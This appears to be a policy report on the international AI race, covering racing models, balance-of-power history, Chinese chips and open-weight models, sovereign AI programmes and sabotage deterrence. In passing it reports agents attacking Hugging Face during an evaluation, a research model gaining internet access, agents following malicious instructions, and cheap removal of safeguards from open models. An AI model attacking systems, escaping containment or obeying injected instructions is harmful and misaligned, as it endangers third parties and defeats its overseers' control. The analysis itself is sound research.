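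The results supported neither of the main preregistered predictions. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the paper's title came from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimated association was slightly in the opposite direction.

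The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had 84% to 90% higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. If developers behave like this, the leader's conduct may influence followers more than the size of its lead does, which fits Amodei's hope that a careful leader can improve the rest of the industry. But the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how companies treat a danger that falls mostly on other people.

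### Racing inside the leading country

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's precautions depend on its margin over the second-placed team, which may be in the same country. A country's dominance therefore does not end the race between its own companies. Two American companies a month apart would race just as hard whether China was seven months or two years behind.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model to illustrate how much difference competition among companies could make during the "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each company decides how much of its compute to use to make its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of every company.

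| Who sets the pace | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule for three companies, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule for three companies, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

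The difference between 18 months and 69 comes from how a company weighs one more month of delay. A company that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the danger and becomes less likely to win the commercial prize. It will accept another month only if delay reduces cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risk, by at least 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, no company loses ground to the others, so a reduction of 0.25% a month is enough. The prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 percentage points, which is most of the gap between the two thresholds.

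These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three companies would choose to race at that speed. The benefit of delay depends on the assumption that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong exposure to the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the companies. The calculation also leaves out what customers lose by waiting.

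The version of Gan's model that limits the delay to 12 months is the most relevant to a national lead. The model has no foreign competitors, but in practice a common rule for American companies could not delay them by 51 months if a Chinese rival were seven months behind and did not join. A 12-month delay would use up the smallest lead that Anthropic wants. In Gan's scenario, it would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, a large reduction that still leaves most of the danger. Reducing the risk further would require China's cooperation or a much longer lead.

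If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so this achieves much less than a common rule. A voluntary promise by all of them to keep to the slower pace would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan expects the White House Accord that leading AI companies signed in September to leave the race as fast as before, because it sets no limit on speed.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) use a different model but reach a similar conclusion about the number of companies. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of the pool on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) to leave it worse off on average. Mergers help in some cases.

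The US government's power to bind most of the leading companies to a common rule may matter more for safety than the country's lead over China. The lead would determine how much delay such a rule could require, but without a rule, competition between American companies could use up the time the lead provides.

### Whether a leader can measure and keep its lead

A government that wants to use up part of its lead has to know how long that lead is. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead should cover, by how much and for how long. The answers matter because Epoch AI's estimates of past gaps between American and Chinese models ranged from four to fourteen months. A government determined to stay first would have to plan for about the shortest gap, and perhaps less, since unreleased Chinese models could be closer to American ones.

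The two sides may also disagree about who is ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to judge its effect on the balance of power differently. If each side feared it was behind, both could hurry even if one had a comfortable lead. They also think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that an American attempt to get there first could start such a race.

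Others object that slowing down would waste the lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who responded to the September proposals by saying that whoever wins AI wins. If Chinese developers keep their current pace, each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month. This is a strong objection to a long slowdown by the United States alone, but a weaker one to using two or three months of a seven-month lead.

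Chinese developers might also slow down if American companies did. The blog post *America First*, which describes its argument as speculation, suggests that American companies could slow down together and stay ahead if foreign models depend heavily on American ones. Distillation makes this somewhat plausible, because a company cannot copy a model that nobody has released. It also creates a tension in Anthropic's proposals. If the United States stopped distillation, its lead would probably grow, but Chinese progress would depend less on American releases, so the lead would shrink faster during an American slowdown.

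Companies could also delay releases while still developing stronger models internally. That would make copying harder and protect the lead, but it would do little to prevent accidents during development. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal evaluation.

### What leaders have done with their leads

The first atomic bomb test is a discouraging precedent. In 1942, as Stafford and colleagues recount, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some concern remained until the test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped drive the project. The United States did not slow down when Germany, its main rival in the race, surrendered two months before the test, though it was still at war with Japan and so had other reasons to hurry.

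Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, is a recent example of a company using its lead for safety. In April 2026 the company gave access only to selected partners, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic reported that developers of the Firefox web browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a rival had released an equally capable model to the public that month, defenders would have had no head start. The case supports the claim that a lead of even a few months can be useful, though Anthropic restricted only the model's release and kept developing stronger ones.

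OpenAI has twice paused some of its own development. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

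The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. They show that a leading developer can stop briefly, but they are weak evidence that a lead makes developers careful. The first pause came weeks after the Hugging Face attack and the second after another security failure, so the incidents probably mattered more than OpenAI's position in the race. OpenAI may not have been ahead, since Karpf described Anthropic as winning that September.

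Anthropic's own delay looks more like a deliberate use of a lead. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model by six weeks and was moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, so Anthropic could repeat the delay several times before Chinese developers caught up, though OpenAI would probably catch up much sooner.

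## How often states have balanced against a dominant power

A leader can slow down without losing its place only if others do not speed up, and fear of the leader is one reason they might. States can balance against a dominant power by building up their own strength, which scholars call *internal* balancing, or by forming alliances, which they call *external* balancing. If states usually do either, a dominant AI power would soon face rivals outside its control, and it would need their agreement to any safety rule meant to cover everyone.

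### Why Waltz expected balancing

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known argument for expecting states to balance against a dominant power, most recently in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). He argued that no authority above states protects them from one another. A state therefore cannot count on a friendly neighbour staying friendly, because governments and interests change. The stronger the neighbour, the more harm a change could do. A dominant state is also hard to predict, since it faces no serious threat and can act or not as it likes. Waltz's example was Bosnia, where he thought the United States intervened largely because the war had become an election issue.

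Waltz argued that even a restrained dominant state makes others uneasy, and that some of them arm or form alliances against it. He cited the reactions to Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. He also expected dominant states to weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad.

Waltz did not think every state balances. Some are too weak, and some prefer *bandwagoning*, or joining the stronger side. Randall Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that states often do this for a share of the gains. Even the coalition against Napoleon was slow to form. Austria and Prussia both sent troops to help him invade Russia in 1812, and turned on him only after the invasion failed.

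Waltz conceded that he could predict from his theory that a new balance would form, but not when, which makes the theory hard to refute. His more specific forecasts are easier to check. In 2000 he named the European Union (or a German-led coalition), China, Japan and, in the more distant future, Russia as candidates to restore the balance. He was right about China. The EU still has no common army, and Japan has not built the nuclear weapons he thought it would eventually want.

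### Strength and threat

Stephen Walt amended the theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states balance against the most threatening state, which may not be the strongest. In his account, how threatening a state is depends on its total resources, how close it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive others think it is.

Walt's theory that states balance against threats explains the Cold War alliances better than strength alone does. The United States was richer than the Soviet Union but an ocean away, while the Soviet army was in Germany, and Western Europe allied with Washington. A theory based only on strength would have predicted an alliance with Moscow. Walt's main evidence came from Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979, in which balancing was much more common than bandwagoning.

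The amendment makes the theory harder to test. Strength is fairly easy to measure, but perceived intentions are not, and a researcher who already knows which alliances formed may be tempted to find a threat behind each one. The amendment also changes the predicted outcome, because if every state balances against its nearest enemy, a more distant state can come to dominate them all without facing a coalition.

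### Land powers and sea powers

In a 2005 study of five centuries of European alliances, starting in 1495, Jack Levy and William Thompson tested whether the great powers allied against the leading land power, and whether they did so more often when it was stronger. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they summarise their finding that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading powers.

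Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, then repeated the analysis for the world's leading sea power and found that balancing against it was much less frequent. When naval power was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller, and great powers allied with the leader more often than against it.

Their explanation is that armies can occupy a country and replace its government, while navies mostly cannot. Sea powers such as the Netherlands, Britain and the United States wanted markets more than their rivals' territory. Other states might resent the terms of trade, but they feared invasion more, and an alliance with the sea power could protect them from a neighbour. Levy and Thompson quote Norman Angell, who wrote in 1915 that the world feared German militarism more than British "marinism" because the latter "does not encroach on social and political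 freedom".

Great powers did not extend their restraint toward each other to everyone else, as British rule in India shows. Sea powers also met resistance when they interfered with trade. During the American War of Independence, France, Spain and the Netherlands fought Britain. Russia, Denmark and Sweden stayed out of the war but formed a league in 1780 to protect their merchant ships from British searches. A state that controls a trade route can thus provoke resistance without threatening to invade anyone.

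### Systems outside modern Europe

Scholars built balance-of-power theory from European history, so that history is a poor test of whether the theory applies elsewhere. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies of other systems, including the Assyrian Middle East, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The contributors examined whether power stayed divided and whether states at least tried to stop a potential conqueror. They counted an alliance with the potential conqueror against a local enemy as bandwagoning.

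One state came to dominate "over and over again", according to Kaufman and colleagues. In China, for example, the state of Qin conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BCE. States often did try to balance, but several things got in the way:

- Each state hoped that others would do the fighting, or could not tell which of several rising powers was the real danger.
- Local rivals were often more worried about each other.
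- Reforms that would have strengthened a state hurt powerful people inside it, who blocked them.
- The rising power could bribe officials or offer individual states a separate deal.

A separate deal can make neighbours much less willing to unite against a rising state, as a small example shows. Suppose the rising state has a strength of 50 and three neighbours have 20 each, so all three must join forces to outmatch it. A neighbour loses 10 by joining and 30 if it is conquered, so it should join only if the chance that both others will join is more than one in three. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 58% likely to join. Now suppose the rising state offers easier terms to any neighbour that stays out, so that it loses only 15. Joining is then worthwhile only if each of the others is at least 91% likely to join.

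New powers at the edge of a system sometimes restored the balance, as Russia and the United States did in Europe. A system that covers the whole world has no such edge, so dominance may be easier to keep now than it was in Qin's time. Ancient states, however, had no nuclear weapons to protect them from a stronger enemy. The cases are good evidence against a universal law of balancing, but weaker evidence about what happens today. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and similarly concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international politics.

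### The United States after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left a *unipolar* system, one with a single great power. Waltz called this the least durable arrangement and expected other great powers to rise. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that it would be durable and peaceful. The United States was so far ahead, he reasoned, that no state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against it, so none would start one, and other states would do better to cooperate.

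Geography strengthened his case, because the United States has oceans on either side, while its potential challengers, such as China, Russia, Japan and Germany, lie near one another. A country that built up enough power to worry Washington would alarm its neighbours first, and they would turn to Washington for help.

Wohlforth's forecast did better for at least fifteen years. Christopher Layne, who like Waltz had predicted that other great powers would soon return, conceded in 2006 that they had been wrong about the timing. He still thought the reasoning was correct and that China might yet confirm it. Jervis (2019), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-29*, noted that the expected coalition had not appeared even after the invasion of Iraq.

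Levy and Thompson did not find this puzzling, since they classed the United States as a sea power. The evidence cannot distinguish their explanation from Wohlforth's, because the United States was both a sea power and far ahead. If its lead shrank, balancing would become more likely by Wohlforth's account, but by Levy and Thompson's it might stay rare as long as other great powers did not fear for their territory.

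### Soft balancing

Some scholars thought states were balancing by nonmilitary means. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, defined *soft balancing* as the use of international institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to delay, frustrate and undermine a stronger state's policies without challenging its military superiority. His main example was the Iraq war, which France, Germany and Russia opposed at the United Nations. Turkey's parliament also refused to let American ground troops invade from Turkish territory. Pape warned that such cooperation could become the basis for military balancing if the United States kept launching preventive wars.

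Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied the same year that ordinary motives better explained the supposed cases of balancing. Russia sold weapons to China and helped Iran build a reactor because its struggling industries needed customers. The EU's planned military force was meant mainly for crises like those in the Balkans, which Washington often wanted Europe to handle. Opposition to the Iraq war was popular with German and Turkish voters.

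Opposing the United States counts as soft balancing only if its strength is part of the reason. If France opposed the war only because it thought the war was a mistake, it would have done the same against a weaker country. Few governments explain their motives clearly enough for others to tell whether American strength was one of them. The critics Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander, whom Kaufman and colleagues cite, considered soft balancing indistinguishable from normal diplomatic friction. The opposition also did not stop the invasion, which began less than three weeks after the Turkish vote.

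Latin American governments did better with a longer campaign against American military interventions in the early twentieth century, which Friedman and Long describe in *"Soft Balancing" avant la Lettre*. The governments could not match the United States and never formed a military alliance against it. They used international law, conferences and public criticism. At a conference in 1933, the United States accepted the principle that no state may intervene in another's affairs, though with reservations that it dropped three years later. The interventions had also become expensive and unpopular in the United States, so the campaign probably deserves only part of the credit. It took decades, and the United States later broke the principle several times. Still, the weaker states ended up with a rule that bound the dominant one on paper, so balancing can sometimes create international rules as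 well as obstruct them.

### Dominance without peace

Some states may reject a dominant state's position even when no coalition forms against it. Monteiro points out in *Unrest Assured* that the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. Those 22 years made up less than 10% of US history but more than 25% of the country's time at war.

Monteiro agreed with Wohlforth that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one. But a weak state that quarrels with the dominant power has no other great power to protect it. It may decide that it needs nuclear weapons, which gives the dominant power a reason to attack before the weak state gets them. If the dominant power withdraws from world affairs, other states have to settle their disputes without it and may fight each other. The period with only one great power is too short to prove this argument, and Monteiro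 presents his cases as illustrations rather than a systematic test.

In a later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro argued that dominance could last in a nuclear world if the dominant state accommodated the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China. States with nuclear weapons can already deter an invasion, so they have less need to match the leader's army. But if the leader tries to hold their economies back, they have a reason to build up militarily even though nobody is about to invade them.

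### How scholars read China's rise

China's growth since then could be the balancing that Waltz predicted, but researchers disagree about whether it has ended unipolarity. *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023) maintains that the system is still closer to unipolarity than to anything else, because the United States has the strongest military, the largest economy, a vast share of leading technology firms and most of the important alliances. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), Shifrinson accepts that the United States is the most powerful country but argues that the same indicators show unipolarity is over. Jennifer Lind (2024) goes further and calls the system bipolar, because China compares well with past superpowers.

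This is partly a dispute over where to draw a line, since all of them rank the United States first and China second. The more important question is why China is building up its forces. Its stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled between 2019 and early 2025, from about 300 to about 600. That looks like internal balancing, although a growing country might expand its forces anyway, and China also has its own aims in Taiwan. Its partnership with Russia is closer to external balancing, but neither country has promised to defend the other.

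China's neighbours have been balancing too. In 2019 Jervis saw little sign of a local coalition against China, but in 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States agreed to cooperate on nuclear-powered submarines, and in 2022 Japan decided to raise its defence spending towards 2% of national income. This fits Walt's emphasis on distance and Wohlforth's on geography, since a distant dominant state can gain allies when a state closer to them rises.

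### When balancing is likely

States are much more likely to compete with a dominant power if they can catch up soon. A country half as strong as the leader, growing at 5% a year against the leader's 2%, needs about 24 years to draw level. Governments seldom fund efforts that take that long to succeed. In AI the wait could be much shorter. A country with a sixth of the leader's compute that tripled its stock every year, while the leader doubled its own, would catch up in about four and a half years. If both doubled, it would never catch up. Large states that can build chips, power stations and models are therefore likely to try hard to match a dominant AI power, especially while its lead is small. Small states are more likely to buy access to AI from one side or the other. If AI began to speed up its own development and the gap widened quickly, fewer states would think competing worthwhile,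 though a desperate rival might take more risks.

The record also suggests that states balance hardest when they fear for their survival. A dominant AI power that mostly sold services would resemble a sea power, and Levy and Thompson's findings suggest that many states would rather join it than resist it. That would change if its AI could disable other countries' defences or find their nuclear submarines, because they could no longer rely on the weapons that now protect them. Promising not to use such a capability would help only a little because, as Waltz argues, the next government may not keep the promise. Monteiro also argues that restricting a rival's economic growth can be enough to provoke a build-up. A country that loses access to chips would probably work harder to replace them than one that can still buy them, even if the gap in capability is the same. It may also suspect that a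 safety rule proposed by the government that cut off its chips is another attempt to hold it back.

Coalitions need trust among their members. A group of middle-sized countries could pool their money and chips to build a frontier model, but each would have to trust the others to keep paying, and the dominant state could offer any that left cheap access to its AI. The three-neighbour example suggests that a few attractive offers could break up such a group. A single large country avoids this problem because it can build up without partners. Diplomatic resistance also needs less trust, since a government loses little by supporting a proposal that others later abandon. A dominant AI power should therefore expect complaints and rival proposals from many countries, but an all-out attempt to match it from only one or two.

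## How rivals and allies respond to American AI dominance

China has tried hardest to match the United States in AI. Most other governments have combined modest programmes of their own with much larger purchases of American technology. Some of this is balancing against American power, and some is ordinary business that would happen even if no state were dominant. Governments rarely state their motives plainly, but the products they favour give some indication. Companies usually buy the best product they can for the money, so when a government pushes them towards a worse one to reduce their dependence on a rival, that suggests a security motive.

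### China's effort to make its own chips

China wanted self-reliance in chips before the American export controls. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan called for 70% of core components and materials to be domestic by 2025. Chinese AI developers still preferred Nvidia's chips. After the controls of October 2022, they could no longer count on foreign supplies, which gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. The fund's third phase, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined.

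The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. This looks like balancing against American power, since companies that already preferred Chinese chips would not need such an order.

So far, Chinese production has replaced only a small part of what the controls took away. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be at most 4% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei then doubled its output every year and Nvidia's never grew, Huawei would need more than four and a half years to catch up.

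The controls probably slowed Chinese AI development. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Chinese buyers also smuggled in hundreds of thousands of chips, which they probably wouldn't have done if domestic ones were good enough. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the controls with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese rivals are finding workarounds. China's lag has stayed at around seven months, but it might have shrunk without the controls.

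American export controls probably sped up China's switch to domestic chips too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Huang wanted the controls lifted, and part of the fall reflects sales that Washington had banned. But Huawei gained buyers, and their orders help pay for better chips. For now, the controls have done more to slow China down than to speed up the switch. The switch could matter more in the long run, because the United States can offer chips in return for safety standards only while China needs American chips.

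### Chinese models that anyone can download

Chinese developers have done much better at spreading substitutes for American models. In August, BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reported that four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese. People have made more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* cites one of them, which researchers in Montreal trained on 20 African languages, as an example of what makes these models attractive abroad.

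Developers have good commercial reasons to give a model away. BOFIT explains that Chinese developers hope to gain users and then sell them cloud and support services. A company short of chips also benefits because users who download a model supply their own computing. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues trace the rise of Chinese open-weight models to late 2022, when the chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT came within two months of each other. The controls may therefore have encouraged openness, but they cannot be the whole explanation, since Meta, an American company with plenty of chips, also released open-weight models.

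The Chinese state now supports this strategy for its own reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also says state investment funds and subsidised compute help leading developers sustain heavy losses. The strategy looks less like ordinary commerce if the state covers those losses to make other countries dependent, though many American AI companies also lose money to win customers.

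### American companies that use Chinese models

The joint report, which the committees' Republican chairs published on 20 November, found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. The article also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that one of them, built into a larger system, would take six months to replace. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would not include this use.

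Airbnb, an American company, uses Chinese AI models without trying to counter American power. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that companies choose these models for their capabilities, lower costs and customisation, and to avoid relying on a few proprietary models. If those reasons are enough for American companies, foreign companies don't need a political motive either.

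Chinese models can carry extra risks for their users. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China, but it doesn't make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

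### Why downloads weaken rules enforced through access

A company that hosts its own model can check who is using it, refuse suspicious requests and close accounts, so a government can regulate all the model's users through that company. The developer loses these controls over copies that people download. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that a user can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

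Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April. In September, according to the committee, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The restriction therefore gave defenders about five months, and no American rule about access to Mythos could extend that period.

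Governments still have some control over how people use open-weight models. The largest ones need several expensive chips to run, so many users rent computing power from cloud companies. Governments could legally require those companies to screen customers or block obvious misuse. These rules wouldn't cover organisations that run models on their own hardware, which probably include the most capable attackers.

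*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models. American alternatives would reduce dependence on China. But if they were as capable as the Chinese models, people could remove the American models' safeguards just as easily, so the United States might win back users without regaining control over how they use AI.

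### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The public had until 15 November to comment, and exporters have to register certain transfers until the final rules take effect.

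The draft is much less restrictive than the number of technologies suggests. It does not cover technology that is already public, or foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. Open-source exports would get nearly automatic licences. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within days.

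The ministry said the controls were not aimed at any country and would help keep AI under human control. American chip controls may still have influenced the ministry, since it pointed out that all major economies restrict such exports. Graham Webster, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, warned against treating openness and security as alternatives. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, published in August, Webster (2026) noted that Xi Jinping had called for both in the same speech and that Beijing had not decided how to balance them.

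The draft could do more than any American rule to keep models with dangerous cyber skills from becoming freely available if officials refused to license them, but it would do very little if they approved open releases almost automatically. A general-purpose model can both write ordinary software and find vulnerabilities, so officials would have to decide when its cyber skills made it too dangerous to release.

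The rules could also give Beijing leverage. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, argues that China is making clear it can cut off its models, though it is not doing so. This leverage would apply mainly to future models, not to those people have already downloaded. The ministry also promised easier exports for some cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted. That would reward countries for joining a Chinese-led group, much as access to American chips can reward alignment with Washington.

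### Sovereign AI programmes

Many American allies and partners are also building their own AI. They call compute, models or data *sovereign* when their own country controls them. Their spending varies widely.

| Country | Commitment | Main stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| France | €109 billion in investment pledges, February 2025 | Build data centres and compete with the leading AI countries |
| Canada | C$2 billion over five years, 2024 budget | Give Canadian researchers and companies more compute |
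| India | About ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years, March 2024 | Provide cheap compute and develop Indian models |
| Britain | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, 2025 | Support British AI companies |

Rohozinski contrasts the French and Canadian figures to show how far Canada has fallen behind. The comparison is misleading because Canada's figure is public spending, while most of the French money was private and much of it foreign. The United Arab Emirates alone pledged €30 billion to €50 billion.

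These governments mostly describe their aims as growth, jobs and better access to compute. Fear of an American cut-off cannot have been the main reason India and Canada started their programmes, which are better explained as industrial policy. Both countries announced them in 2024, before President Trump returned to office and two years before foreign users lost access to Fable 5.

That fear has since become more important. In 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him, although Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative. Rohozinski, who wants allies to own their AI, argues that a president can change the terms of access to American models at any time. He thinks the case for DeepSeek gets stronger each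 time the United States tightens chip controls.

Most of the programmes would give only partial protection against a cut-off. Switzerland released Apertus, a fully open model, in September 2025. Nobody abroad can switch off a copy on a Swiss server, but the supercomputer that trained it uses Nvidia chips. A government worried mainly about losing access to American AI would also want spare chips and staff who could keep essential services running. If its main worry were the economy, it would support start-ups and invite foreign companies to build data centres. So far most governments have spent more visibly on industry than on backup systems.

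European military AI is growing quickly too, but mostly in response to Russia. Chatham House, a London research institute, puts EU members' defence spending at about €381 billion in 2025, nearly double the level a decade earlier, and links the growth of military AI to the war in Ukraine. Europe is balancing against a threatening neighbour, as Walt would expect. The buildup may also eventually make Europe less dependent on American technology.

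Sovereign programmes have mixed effects on safety. They add more developers to regulate, though none is close to the frontier. They also train people who can test models, which helps governments judge what foreign companies tell them. But a government with a national AI company has a reason to protect it from strict rules. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding obligations for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, partly out of concern for companies such as France's Mistral. The EU kept binding obligations in the final law, but the dispute shows that efforts to catch up can weaken support for regulation.

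### Buying American AI and joining American groups

Much of the spending on sovereign AI goes to American companies. Nvidia said in August 2025 that it expected more than $20 billion in revenue from sovereign AI that financial year, over twice as much as the year before. South Korea's government and several of its largest companies agreed that October to install more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. American technology companies pledged to invest £31 billion in Britain in September 2025, about sixty times the maximum budget of Britain's Sovereign AI Unit. These purchases do not prove political loyalty, since customers may simply want the best products, but they are hard to reconcile with a determined effort to escape American influence.

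The United States has also organised some of these countries into Pax Silica, the supply-chain group that the Netherlands joined in June. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration in December 2025. The United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India joined early in 2026. The members hope to rely less on China for minerals and manufacturing, so they seem to be balancing against China more than accepting everything Washington wants.

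Membership does little directly for AI safety, because the declaration concerns secure supplies of minerals, energy and chips and doesn't require members to test their models. The group could be a starting point for safety standards, since it includes several countries that China or the United States cannot easily replace as suppliers, but members have not agreed to regulate AI by joining.

The United States has attached conditions to the Gulf states' access to advanced chips. In November 2025 it authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. These requirements are mainly meant to keep the chips away from China, but the United States could use the same kind of licence to require safety testing.

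### Threats to sabotage a bid for dominance

A state that cannot catch up might threaten to stop the leader instead. This idea is mostly theoretical and depends on what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that a small lead grows rapidly. They think the leader could then develop weapons or defences that make its rivals' armed forces useless, even their nuclear weapons.

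Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no major power would wait for a rival to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. If a rival seemed close, a state could expect either to be at its mercy or to suffer with everyone else when the rival lost control of its AI. The state would therefore try to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in an extreme case, by physically attacking data centres. If every state expected such sabotage, none would try for a monopoly. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and thought it already described the position of the leading AI powers.

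In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from similar assumptions but expect a race to end badly. If superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, a rational rival has a reason to attack before that state builds it. A race would therefore raise the risk of war between great powers, and it would also raise the risk of losing control of AI. They recommend international cooperation and argue that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if it were confident the other would too.

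Suppose each of two rival states gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If racing alone were worth 4, it would do better by racing whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman think the danger of war and loss of control makes 2 more realistic than 4, though a leading state that expected to win safely would disagree.

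Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND (2025) doubted that threats of sabotage would be credible or stabilising. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage would have to come earlier, when the attacker could only guess how far along the rival was, and the rival could move its work to other data centres. An attack on data centres in a country with nuclear weapons could also start a major war.

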